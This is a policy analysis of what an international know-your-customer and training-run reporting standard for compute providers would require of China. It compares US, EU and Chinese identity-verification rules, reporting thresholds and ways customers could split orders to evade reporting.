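# What a common compute customer standard would require of China

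## What a common customer standard is and why China matters to it

A common customer standard for compute would be a set of rules, shared between countries, requiring compute providers to verify who their large customers are and to tell an authority when one of them trains a very large AI model. Compute is processing power, counted in arithmetic operations or in the chips that perform them. Compute providers are the companies that rent it out, usually cloud companies or data-centre operators. Researchers have proposed several versions of such a scheme since 2023, but no common standard exists, and the talks that Washington and Beijing held in 2026 did not produce one. What China would have to change, disclose or accept therefore depends heavily on which duties the drafters include.

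### Why a provider can see a training run

A developer trains a large model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. Training a model near the frontier on a single top-end chip would take thousands of years, so the developer splits the work over many chips, which have to exchange results after every step. Slow connections would leave expensive hardware idle, so the chips sit close together on a dedicated high-speed network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says such clusters contain thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers can pay for a cluster that size up front, and many rent instead.

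Renting leaves a record because cloud companies bill for chips by the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can convert those chip-hours into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Nvidia's H100, a chip analysts use as a yardstick, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Running 30,000 of them for 100 days takes 72 million chip-hours. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the run comes to about 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

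The bill is only a rough measure, though. It does not show how efficiently the chips ran, and Egan and Heim estimated that experiments could bring a developer's total compute use to two to four times that of the final training run. It also does not show whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one for users, which engineers call inference. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably tell training from inference using technical data it already holds. A provider cannot see finer details, such as what data went into the model, unless the customer opens its systems.

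Providers also find it easier to identify large customers, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team that has met the customer. A customer can still hide by splitting its order among several providers or buying through shell companies, and this will go undetected under a rule that only requires checking each provider's records separately.

### From banks to data centres

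Egan and Heim's proposed remedy comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC. American banks must identify each customer, verify its beneficial owners (the natural persons who ultimately own or control a company), monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and most banks ignored it until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

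Banking also has an international standard-setter, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF writes the common standard and publishes lists of countries that fall short, and each member puts the standard into its own law. A separate network, the Egmont Group, helps 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information.

After Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI, Egan and Heim worked out a detailed scheme. They wanted the US government to set a threshold at about the compute used for GPT-4, then the leading model, and to revise it as training methods improved. Above the threshold, a provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also record each beneficial owner's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. The provider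 would ask what the compute was for, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government.

One of the main purposes of Egan and Heim's proposal, alongside public safety, was to close a gap in US export controls. In 2023 a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could rent them through the cloud, and US providers had no duty to check. The proposal lists strong links to a "country of concern" as a sign of high risk. The prospective partners it discusses are the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, and it suggests that Washington could ultimately enforce the scheme by withholding chips. It also calls for an intergovernmental body modelled on FATF. Drafters of a standard that includes China could keep the threshold and the identity fields and invite Beijing to join that body, but Beijing would be unlikely to sign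 a text that treats Chinese ownership in itself as a warning sign.

Heim and colleagues widened the provider's job in 2024. In their account a provider can act in four roles:

- as a securer, it protects models and data against theft;
- as a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much compute;
- as a verifier, it checks identities and the broad features of a workload;
- as an enforcer, it cuts off customers who break the rules.

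They treat reporting separately. A provider may keep records for years and release them only on a legal demand, or the law may require it to report each large training run without being asked.

Governments have adopted little of this. The 2023 executive order directed the US Commerce Department to make American providers verify foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not brought it into force when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on overseas data centres that supply compute to companies headquartered in China, covered in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* (2026). That rule is a unilateral export control that China has no part in running. The global schemes are still only proposals.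 The most far-reaching is probably the one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which makes customer checks one of about ten mechanisms for halting any training run above a set limit.

### Verifying, reporting and sharing

Proposals tend to conflate three duties that drafters should keep separate. Verification requires the provider to establish who the customer is. Reporting requires the provider to notify an authority, normally in its own country, that a customer is using a large amount of compute to train a model. This notice is called a training-run report. Sharing requires that authority to pass all or part of the report to another government or an international body.

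Suppose an AI company in Shanghai rents 30,000 chips from Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba verifies the customer by checking its registration and tracing its owners, and stores the file on a server in China. It then reports the run by sending a notice to a ministry in Beijing. At this point no data has left China or reached a foreign official. China's restrictions on exporting data begin to apply when an official in Beijing forwards the notice to Washington or an international secretariat.

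China could therefore, without contradiction, accept full verification, and even reporting, while refusing to share any records. Banking has a similar division. Banks keep their customers' files and send suspicious cases to a national authority, while countries exchange information through separate channels.

If a standard requires only that cloud providers verify their customers, other governments cannot see whether they do. FATF addresses this problem in banking by sending evaluators to assess a country's whole system, without requiring the country to hand over its banks' customer files. Getting Beijing to admit similar evaluators for Chinese clouds, and Washington to trust their findings, would be harder than the identity checks themselves.

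### The Chinese laws and the bodies that apply them

Three statutes set most of the legal terms.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and with amendments effective from January 2026, requires network operators to verify users' real identities, keep network logs for at least six months and assist the police and state security agencies. It also requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and important data inside China.

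The Data Security Law (DSL), in force since September 2021, covers all kinds of data and ranks it by the harm a leak or misuse could do, with stricter protection for a class called "important data". It forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authority.

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people, which would include the names and identity numbers of a customer's owners. Companies may send this information abroad only through routes the law specifies. Like the DSL, the PIPL also bans giving data to foreign courts and police without approval.

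Several bodies apply these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates the rules on network data and runs the security assessments for data exports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses cloud and data-centre businesses. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, supervises network security and can demand records from network operators. The Ministry of State Security handles counter-espionage. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023 under the state planning agency, steers policy on data and the national build-out of computing centres. None of them is an obvious counterpart to the US Commerce Department, so a standard with a reporting duty would have to name the Chinese recipient or leave Beijing to choose one. The choice matters because reporting to a licensing ministry is different from reporting to a security service.

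### Who holds China's compute, and how much there is

A handful of companies dominate the commercial market. The research firm IDC valued China's AI cloud market at 68.4 billion yuan in 2025, according to Sina Finance's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026). Alibaba had 29.7 per cent of it, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) 14.7 per cent, Baidu 8.2 per cent and Huawei 7.9 per cent. Huawei is more important than its share implies, because it also designs China's leading AI chips and leads the hybrid cloud market. Hybrid clouds join a customer's own servers to rented ones, and Sina's *中国混合云市场首破千亿！华为拿下最大份额* (2026) cites IDC data showing that Huawei has the largest share of that market. The three state-owned telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, also run large clouds.

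These shares measure the market for AI cloud services and leave out compute that companies keep for their own use. All four market leaders that IDC lists also train their own models, so a standard that covered only outside customers would miss some of China's biggest developers. Heim and colleagues saw the same problem in the United States and wanted the rules to cover in-house use.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much AI compute China has, and the government may not know either. The most useful public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk. It adds up chips from every source ChinaTalk could trace and converts them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

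| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, legally bought | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the workloads Chinese companies run and also arrived at about 2.8 million. But the article's author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. Its smuggling figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 through 2025, nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure. Still, the overall proportion fits the writer Dan Wang's judgement, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that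 the United States has about seven times China's capacity.

The bottom row of the table shows how much compute a standard could cover without China. Over a third of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries, much of it in Southeast Asia, where providers are subject to their host governments' rules and, in many cases, to American export rules. Those providers could verify their Chinese customers whether or not Beijing agreed. This overseas compute seems useful for large training runs, because the chips in a training cluster need fast connections to each other, while their distance from the engineers hardly matters. ChinaTalk doubts that it is of much use for such runs, because of the delay in sending signals to and from China. The remaining 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China, and no provider there will report on them under a common standard unless the Chinese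 government tells it to.

Single sites in China are already big enough to matter. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then matched that to Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B are running there, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

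That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in compute per unit of that memory to roughly triple over the same period.

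A reporting threshold, however, is an absolute number. If Huawei gave one customer the whole Horinger site, and the chips ran at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier (which is uncertain for Chinese hardware), that customer would pass 10^26 operations in just over five weeks.

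## The Western duties a standard would be built from

The drafters of a common customer standard will borrow from rules that Western governments have already written. The US Commerce Department's unfinished proposal of January 2024 gives the fullest account of a cloud company's duties. The department's remote access rule of November 2026 is in force and has more exact numbers, but it is meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips. The EU's AI Act requires the company that trains the model to give notice, and places no duties on the data centre operator.

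### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered "infrastructure as a service", cloud services that let customers rent servers and run their own software on them. It was meant to carry out the Biden order of October 2023 and President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then move on to new ones.

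Providers would have had to verify every foreign customer and record at least its name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which it used the account. Companies that commented on an earlier draft told BIS that the industry had no uniform practice and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it.

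A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices to prevent abuse. Under a common standard, each government would have to trust the exemptions that the others granted.

The proposal also required providers to report some training runs. According to *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024), a provider had fifteen days to file a report once it knew that a foreign customer's use of its service could result in a large model of the kind the proposal covered. The report identified the customer and covered the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, training practices such as the type of AI chip used, and the measures protecting the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training.

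The BIS draft was vague about which models would trigger a report. It mentioned models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" and left the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions later. Welch and Fist objected that providers needed a criterion they could measure in advance. They also objected to the field on training practices, because the American cloud company filing the report often competes directly with the lab it is reporting on. The same would be true of Alibaba and the other leading Chinese clouds.

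This rule applied only to foreign customers, so an American lab renting the same cluster would not have appeared in any report. If Beijing adopted the text with the nationalities reversed, Alibaba would report its foreign customers but not its Chinese ones, which are the customers other governments most want to know about. A common standard would therefore have to cover customers of every nationality.

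The reseller provisions are harder to adapt. A foreign reseller is a company abroad that buys capacity from an American cloud and sells it on. American providers would have had to make their resellers verify customers, and to stop supplying any reseller that did not report large training runs. The provider would have passed the reseller's reports to the Commerce Department without involving the reseller's own government. A Chinese reseller could hardly take part, since it would be sending customers' details to Washington that no Chinese authority had seen.

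The Commerce Secretary would also have gained the power to cut off foreign users or make their access conditional. This power would have covered a single person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or a whole jurisdiction where a significant number of people resold or used American cloud services for such activity. Welch and Fist report that providers would have had 180 days to comply, and that a restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it. Some commenters warned BIS that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to clouds based in other countries. A common standard would reduce that problem if those clouds applied the same checks. But Beijing seems very unlikely to sign an agreement that let Washington cut off China on its own finding. A joint decision, like those FATF takes when it lists a country, would be easier to defend.

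The proposal imposes no duties today. President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training-run reports and the reseller duties. His own 2021 order still stands, so the department could in principle finalize the provisions on identity checks and its power to cut off users, but it has not done so.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy, a gap that Egan and Heim wanted to close. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China, or with a parent there, needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at a site in another country. The law firm Wiley traces the different treatment of renting to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote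 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap by regulating the chips rather than the cloud service. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies. BIS decides each application case by case. The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Shanghai company, it needs a licence at that point. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

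Under the rule, a customer's status depends on whether it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese. The beneficial-owner test in the 2024 proposal goes further and traces ownership past the parent company to a natural person.

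**Due diligence.** BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places, and they cannot protect themselves by not asking. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law has included awareness of a high probability since 1996, and that BIS settled a case on that basis for $140 million in July 2025. BIS guidance from May 2025 had already listed warning signs, including a customer whose headquarters the seller could not establish and a cloud company that could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. The guidance also advised extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Morgan Lewis warns that a customer's signed statement about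 itself may not be enough to resolve a warning sign.

A volume of compute is significant if its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export controls, exceeds 12,000,000. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the figure applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's compute across linked sites.

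Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions".

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. A cluster that trains a recommender can also train a language model, so a data centre has to know what its customer is doing with the chips to rely on the exception.

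The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions as one possible consequence.

A drafter could reuse much of this rule, including its threshold, its treatment of linked sites and its tracing of parent companies, but not its purpose. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing chip restrictions by computing remotely. Under the rule, a provider that discovers a customer's parent company is in Shanghai may have to turn the customer away or apply for a licence. Under a common standard, the provider would record the parent company in a report and continue the service. Chinese companies would be ordinary customers, Chinese clouds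 would check customers, and a Chinese authority would receive the reports.

This difference affects how honestly customers are likely to answer. A company that could lose its compute by naming its parent company has a strong reason to hide that parent. A common standard would give it less reason to do so, but only if governments could not use the reports to enforce export controls. If Washington could, Chinese customers would have the same reason to hide their parent companies as they do under the remote access rule.

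Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a new American rule, it considers applications case by case if they meet certain conditions. One condition, according to Morgan Lewis, is that the final recipient must vet its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places. A Chinese data centre that wants these chips would therefore check its customers to an American standard, and some of their names would go to Washington. This participation would be one-sided, since Beijing would receive nothing in return. Morgan Lewis also notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls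 apply to them.

### Notice from the developer in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, which it calls the "provider" (not to be confused with a compute provider). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the notice that the model nonetheless poses no such risk. The duty has applied since August 2025 to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, including Chinese companies.

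Unlike a cloud company, a developer knows how efficiently the chips ran and can add up the compute it used at several clouds and on its own chips, so splitting the work between providers does not lower its total. But the Commission relies on the developer to come forward, and a lab that trains a model only for the Chinese market has no obligations to the Commission. A report from the compute provider would cover that lab too, and would give an authority a figure to compare with the developer's own.

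### A sample training-run report

Whether China could accept a training-run report depends on its contents. The sample report below is invented, but most of its fields come from the American rules. The customer is an AI company in Shanghai that rents chips from a Chinese cloud.

| Field | Entry in the sample report | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer name and ID | Registered name and company registration number | 2024 US proposal |
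| Beneficial owner | Each person with substantial control or at least 25 per cent | 2024 US proposal |
| Payment source | The company's account at a named Chinese bank | 2024 US proposal |
| Chip type and number | 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 16-bit operations a second | 2024 US proposal for the type; remote access rule for the quantity |
| Site | Address of one data centre in China | Remote access rule, which counts by data centre |
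| Dates | First and last day of a 90-day run | 2024 US proposal |
| Purpose | Training a general-purpose language model | Remote access rule, for its recommender exception |
| Weight security | How the customer protects the weights from theft | 2024 US proposal |

The sample leaves out the location of the ultimate parent. The American rule uses that field to sort customers by country, which a standard with China as a member would not need to do.

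The authority can work out the size of the run from the chip and date fields. The one number it has to assume is utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that the customer achieves in practice. At 40 per cent, the sum is:

10,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The result is about three times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The utilisation assumption need not be exact, because the run would pass that threshold at anything above 13 per cent. Even at 100 per cent, it would reach only 7.8 × 10^25, below the threshold of 10^26 in the Biden order.

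A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The sample chip performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 16,000. That is realistic for an H200-class chip, which BIS places below 21,000 in its January 2026 rule. The cluster's total is 160 million TPP, more than 13 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

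### What each threshold catches

A data centre that rents 750 of these chips to a Chinese company is exactly at the American threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750), and one more chip takes it over. Those 750 chips, again at 40 per cent utilisation, perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need 386 days to reach 10^25.

| Threshold | Sample run, 10,000 chips | Cluster of 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
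| 12 million TPP (remote access rule) | Over by a factor of 13 from the first day | Exactly at the limit |
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | Passed after 29 days | Passed after 386 days |
| 10^26 operations (Biden order, revoked) | Would take 289 days | Would take more than ten years |

The gap is so wide because the thresholds measure different things. TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at any one moment, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips or what it does with them. A company that rents 1,000 chips for a week to answer its users' questions exceeds the American threshold without having trained anything. The EU figure measures the computation used to train a particular model, so it doesn't cover that company.

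A capacity threshold is easier for a compute provider to apply than an operations threshold. The provider can read the number of chips from the contract before the service begins, without estimating utilisation or distinguishing training from other work. It can apply an operations threshold in advance only by relying on the customer's stated dates and purpose, and a customer can later extend a 25-day contract.

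A developer's choice of number format also affects the two measures differently. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the sample chip would perform 2,000 trillion operations a second, but its TPP would still be 16,000 because the halved bit length offsets the doubled speed. The operations count for the same 90 days would double to 6.2 × 10^25. A standard with an operations threshold should therefore state how it counts operations of different lengths, or the number format could determine whether a developer's run is reportable.

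A customer could split its orders to stay under either threshold. Under a capacity threshold, it could rent 700 chips from each of fifteen unconnected providers. The slow links between sites would make this a poor way to train one large model, but it would work for many smaller jobs. Under an operations threshold that each provider applied separately, a customer could train a model for three weeks at one cloud, then copy the partly trained model to another and continue there. An authority would need a customer ID common to all providers to match the two clouds' reports. A standard should also say whether related companies count together, since eight subsidiaries with 100 chips each would jointly exceed a 750-chip threshold.

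A sensible draft would probably use both measures. Capacity could trigger the identity check when the customer signs the contract, and the expected number of operations could trigger the report. A threshold of 12 million TPP would not overload Chinese providers with paperwork. ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of compute inside China, enough for at most 2,400 customers of that size at any one time.

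## Verifying the customer: real-name registration compared with Western checks

A Chinese cloud already has to establish the legal identity of every customer, however small the order, a duty American clouds don't have in any comparable form. But Chinese law does not require the cloud to find out who owns the customer, which account the customer pays from, or what the customer wants the chips for. The sample report has a field for each of these.

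### What a customer must prove

Real-name registration is the Chinese requirement that users prove their legal identity before they receive network services. The *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013, available in English from DigiChina) were an early example, in which MIIT ordered phone companies to register their users. Most Chinese online accounts need a phone number, so an account can usually be traced through that number to someone's ID card.

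The Cybersecurity Law applied the same principle to internet services in 2017. Its real-name rule was Article 24 until the amendments of January 2026, and is now Article 26. Network operators must "require users to provide their true identity information" when they agree a contract, and may not serve anyone who refuses, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article covers network access, domain names, phone lines and services such as publishing information or instant messaging. It does not mention cloud services, so a company renting chips to train a model could argue that it is buying none of these. The amendments did not settle the point. They raised penalties but left operators' obligations unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

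Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires providers to refuse certain services, including "server hosting, space rental, cloud services", to anyone who withholds their real identity. The requirement has no size threshold and applies even when there is no suspicion of fraud.

The fines are modest for a business of this size. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that serves unidentified customers is first ordered to correct the problem, and is fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. The fraud law allows a fine of that size immediately, and up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) in serious cases. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the sample run of 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost the customer about $43 million, so the maximum fine would be less than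 2 per cent of the contract. Both laws also let the authorities revoke a provider's licence, which is a more serious threat than the fines.

An individual proves identity with an ID card, and a company with its unified social credit code, the number that the Chinese state gives every registered organisation. Cloud providers commonly match an individual's face to the ID card. For a company, they commonly check the business licence and then either scan the legal representative's face or send a small test payment to the company's bank account. These steps show that the company exists and that someone entitled to act for it opened the cloud account.

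Customers who use their servers to run a public website must also file with the authorities. Microsoft warns Azure customers in mainland China that the local operator, 21Vianet Blue Cloud, may suspend their access if they do not complete the filing within 30 days. A lab that only trains a model on rented chips would probably have nothing to file until it offered the model to the public.

### The national network ID

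Since July 2025, individuals have also been able to prove their identity online with a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the holder's identity without revealing it. Measures issued by the Ministry of Public Security and five other bodies let anyone with a Chinese identity document apply for one. The holder can register for online services with the number or with a digital certificate that carries it, and a state platform confirms that it belongs to a real person. The system is voluntary. More than six million people had activated an ID before the measures took effect, according to Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*.

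A provider that accepts a network number should not demand further details in plain text unless the user consents or a law or administrative regulation requires them. The provider may therefore know that its customer is a verified person without knowing the person's name, but it would need the names of beneficial owners to complete the sample report. Only China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, can issue administrative regulations, so a ministry probably could not create the necessary exception by itself.

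Drafters could also use the design in training-run reports, replacing each owner's name with a code that only the customer's home authority could convert back. A foreign recipient could then tell that the same person was behind two reports without learning who it was. China already runs a service with the technology to do this. The fraud law envisages both individuals and companies using it, but the 2025 measures provide it only to natural persons.

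### Checking again after the account is open

An identity check at the start of a contract is weak evidence of who is using the chips six months later. China's fraud law requires internet companies to verify an account again if their monitoring links it to suspected fraud, but training a large model would not normally trigger that second check.

In July 2026 the CAC published, for a second round of comment, a draft revision of the rules on internet information services that would broaden providers' duties. Providers would have to verify users by network ID, identity card number or social credit code, and keep the verified information during the service and for a period afterwards. They would also have to run "dynamic" checks on existing accounts and restrict or close any whose details did not match the real user. The draft would also ban people from using false identities or illegally obtained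 accounts, and from helping others avoid verification.

MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the draft has grown from 27 articles to 94 and combines duties now scattered across dozens of rules. It changes less on accounts than its length suggests, because other regulations already contain its account provisions (Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026, in *China Legal Update*). The comment period closed on 2 August 2026, and Beijing does not appear to have adopted the draft since. Its identity article names access, information and domain-name services "and others" but not cloud services, and the duty to keep checking falls on information services. A business that rents out bare chips might therefore escape the continuing checks, and a drafter of the common standard should not count those checks as existing Chinese law.

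A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would add to these duties and put the police ministry in charge of preventing cybercrime. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that providers would have to recheck identities for accounts in high-crime areas or periods and for accounts with abnormal activity. A sudden order for thousands of chips might count as abnormal, but the drafters seem to have had scams in mind.

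Human Rights Watch objects to the whole real-name registration system because it lets the authorities identify people who comment online. A Western government that accepted this registration as proof of compliance with a common standard could therefore appear to endorse the system. The standard can avoid this by applying only to very large customers, and so not to individuals who post on social media.

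### The identity fields compared

Four fields in the sample report concern the customer's identity or intentions. Chinese law requires a cloud to fill in one of them.

| Field in the sample report | What a Chinese cloud must establish | Who in China already has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Customer name and ID | The customer's real identity | The company registry, or the police for an individual |
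| Beneficial owner | Nothing | The central bank's register and the customer's own bank |
| Payment source | Nothing as part of the identity check | The customer's bank and the cloud's billing department |
| Purpose | Nothing, although it must watch for use in fraud | The customer, and perhaps the cloud's sales staff |

China is well ahead of the United States in verifying a customer's name and ID. American cloud providers normally ask for very little, and a customer could invent most of the details that the 2024 proposal would have added. A Chinese provider can check an ID number or credit code against government records, which will not include an invented company.

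The credit code could also serve as the common customer ID that an authority needs to spot orders split across providers. The fraud law requires the central bank and the banking regulator to set up a mechanism that counts the accounts a customer holds at different banks. A similar mechanism for compute would add up the chips that each credit code rents from Alibaba, Huawei and other providers. It would miss orders split among related companies, because each subsidiary has its own code.

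These checks work best for Chinese customers. A company registered in Singapore or Delaware has no social credit code unless it sets up a business in China, so a Chinese provider has to judge its foreign documents as any other provider would. American cloud providers have the same difficulty with customers registered abroad. Under a common standard, the government where a customer is registered could confirm to the provider's government that the customer exists. Company names and registration numbers are public in many countries, so this would probably be the easiest information exchange in the scheme to agree on.

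Neither real-name article requires a cloud provider to ask whether foreigners control its customer. The sample report leaves out the location of the ultimate parent, so China would not need a new rule on that point, but the beneficial-owner field would still reveal a foreign owner.

### The register of beneficial owners

China collects ownership information, but for a different purpose. In November 2024 the central bank and the market regulator opened a national register of beneficial owners, some years after FATF's evaluators criticised the country's ownership records. Most companies and partnerships must list the individuals who ultimately hold at least 25 per cent of the shares, profits or votes, or who otherwise control the business. If nobody qualifies, the company lists whoever runs it day to day. Existing companies had a year to file.

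This definition is very close to the one in the 2024 American proposal. In the sample report, a Chinese company could use the same names it has already given the register.

A small company is exempt from filing if its registered capital is no more than 10 million yuan, all its shareholders are individuals, and it declares that nobody else controls or profits from it. The company registry still records the shareholders, but a shell company set up to rent chips under borrowed names could qualify.

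The register is not open to the public. Government agencies can use it for their official duties. Banks, and some other businesses that must prevent money laundering, can look up their customers through the central bank. Cloud companies have no such duty, so they have no access.

Chinese central bank rules in force since January 2026 require financial institutions to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers and take reasonable steps to verify them. Banks must check riskier customers more closely and consider how well their sources support one another. So when a Shanghai AI company pays Alibaba from its bank account, the bank has already had to establish who owns the company, while Alibaba has not had to.

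China could fill the field in two ways. It could give large compute providers access to the register and require them to check their customers against it, as in the banking model. Or providers could report only the customer's credit code, and the Chinese authority could look up the owners itself. The second option seems better for a first version because it would need less new law, and providers would not have to handle the home addresses and document numbers that Egan and Heim wanted them to collect. Its main weakness is that companies file their own entries, so the register may omit the person giving the orders. A salesperson at the provider may know this but would have no duty to report it.

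### Resold compute and borrowed accounts

Real-name registration establishes who opened an account but is much less reliable as evidence of who is using it. If a reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on, the provider's file contains the reseller's genuine credit code but nothing about the company that trains the model. If a verified customer lends its account to someone else, the check fails because the file, though accurate, doesn't identify the actual user. More accurate state databases do not help with either problem.

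Article 31 of China's fraud law already bans people from illegally selling, renting out or lending internet accounts, and from helping others pass a real-name check. Police can confiscate the proceeds and fine offenders up to ten times that amount. Unlike the fine for cloud providers, this one has no fixed maximum, so it could be large in a case involving millions of dollars' worth of compute. But it is unclear how far the ban applies beyond fraud. For example, a university that let a partner company use its spare chips might not be lending an account "illegally".

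A supervisor would look for mismatches between the customer on file and the customer's behaviour. The most useful is probably a mismatch between a company's size and its spending. At $2 per chip-hour, the sample run would cost about 294 million yuan, which is 29 times the capital limit for exemption from the ownership register. A company below that limit would have to explain where the money came from. Other signs include a payment from an unrelated company, a change in who controls the account soon after verification, and supposedly separate customers who share a bank account or an administrator. None of these signs is proof on its own, because a start-up may have little registered capital but plenty of investors' money, and one technician may run accounts for several honest clients.

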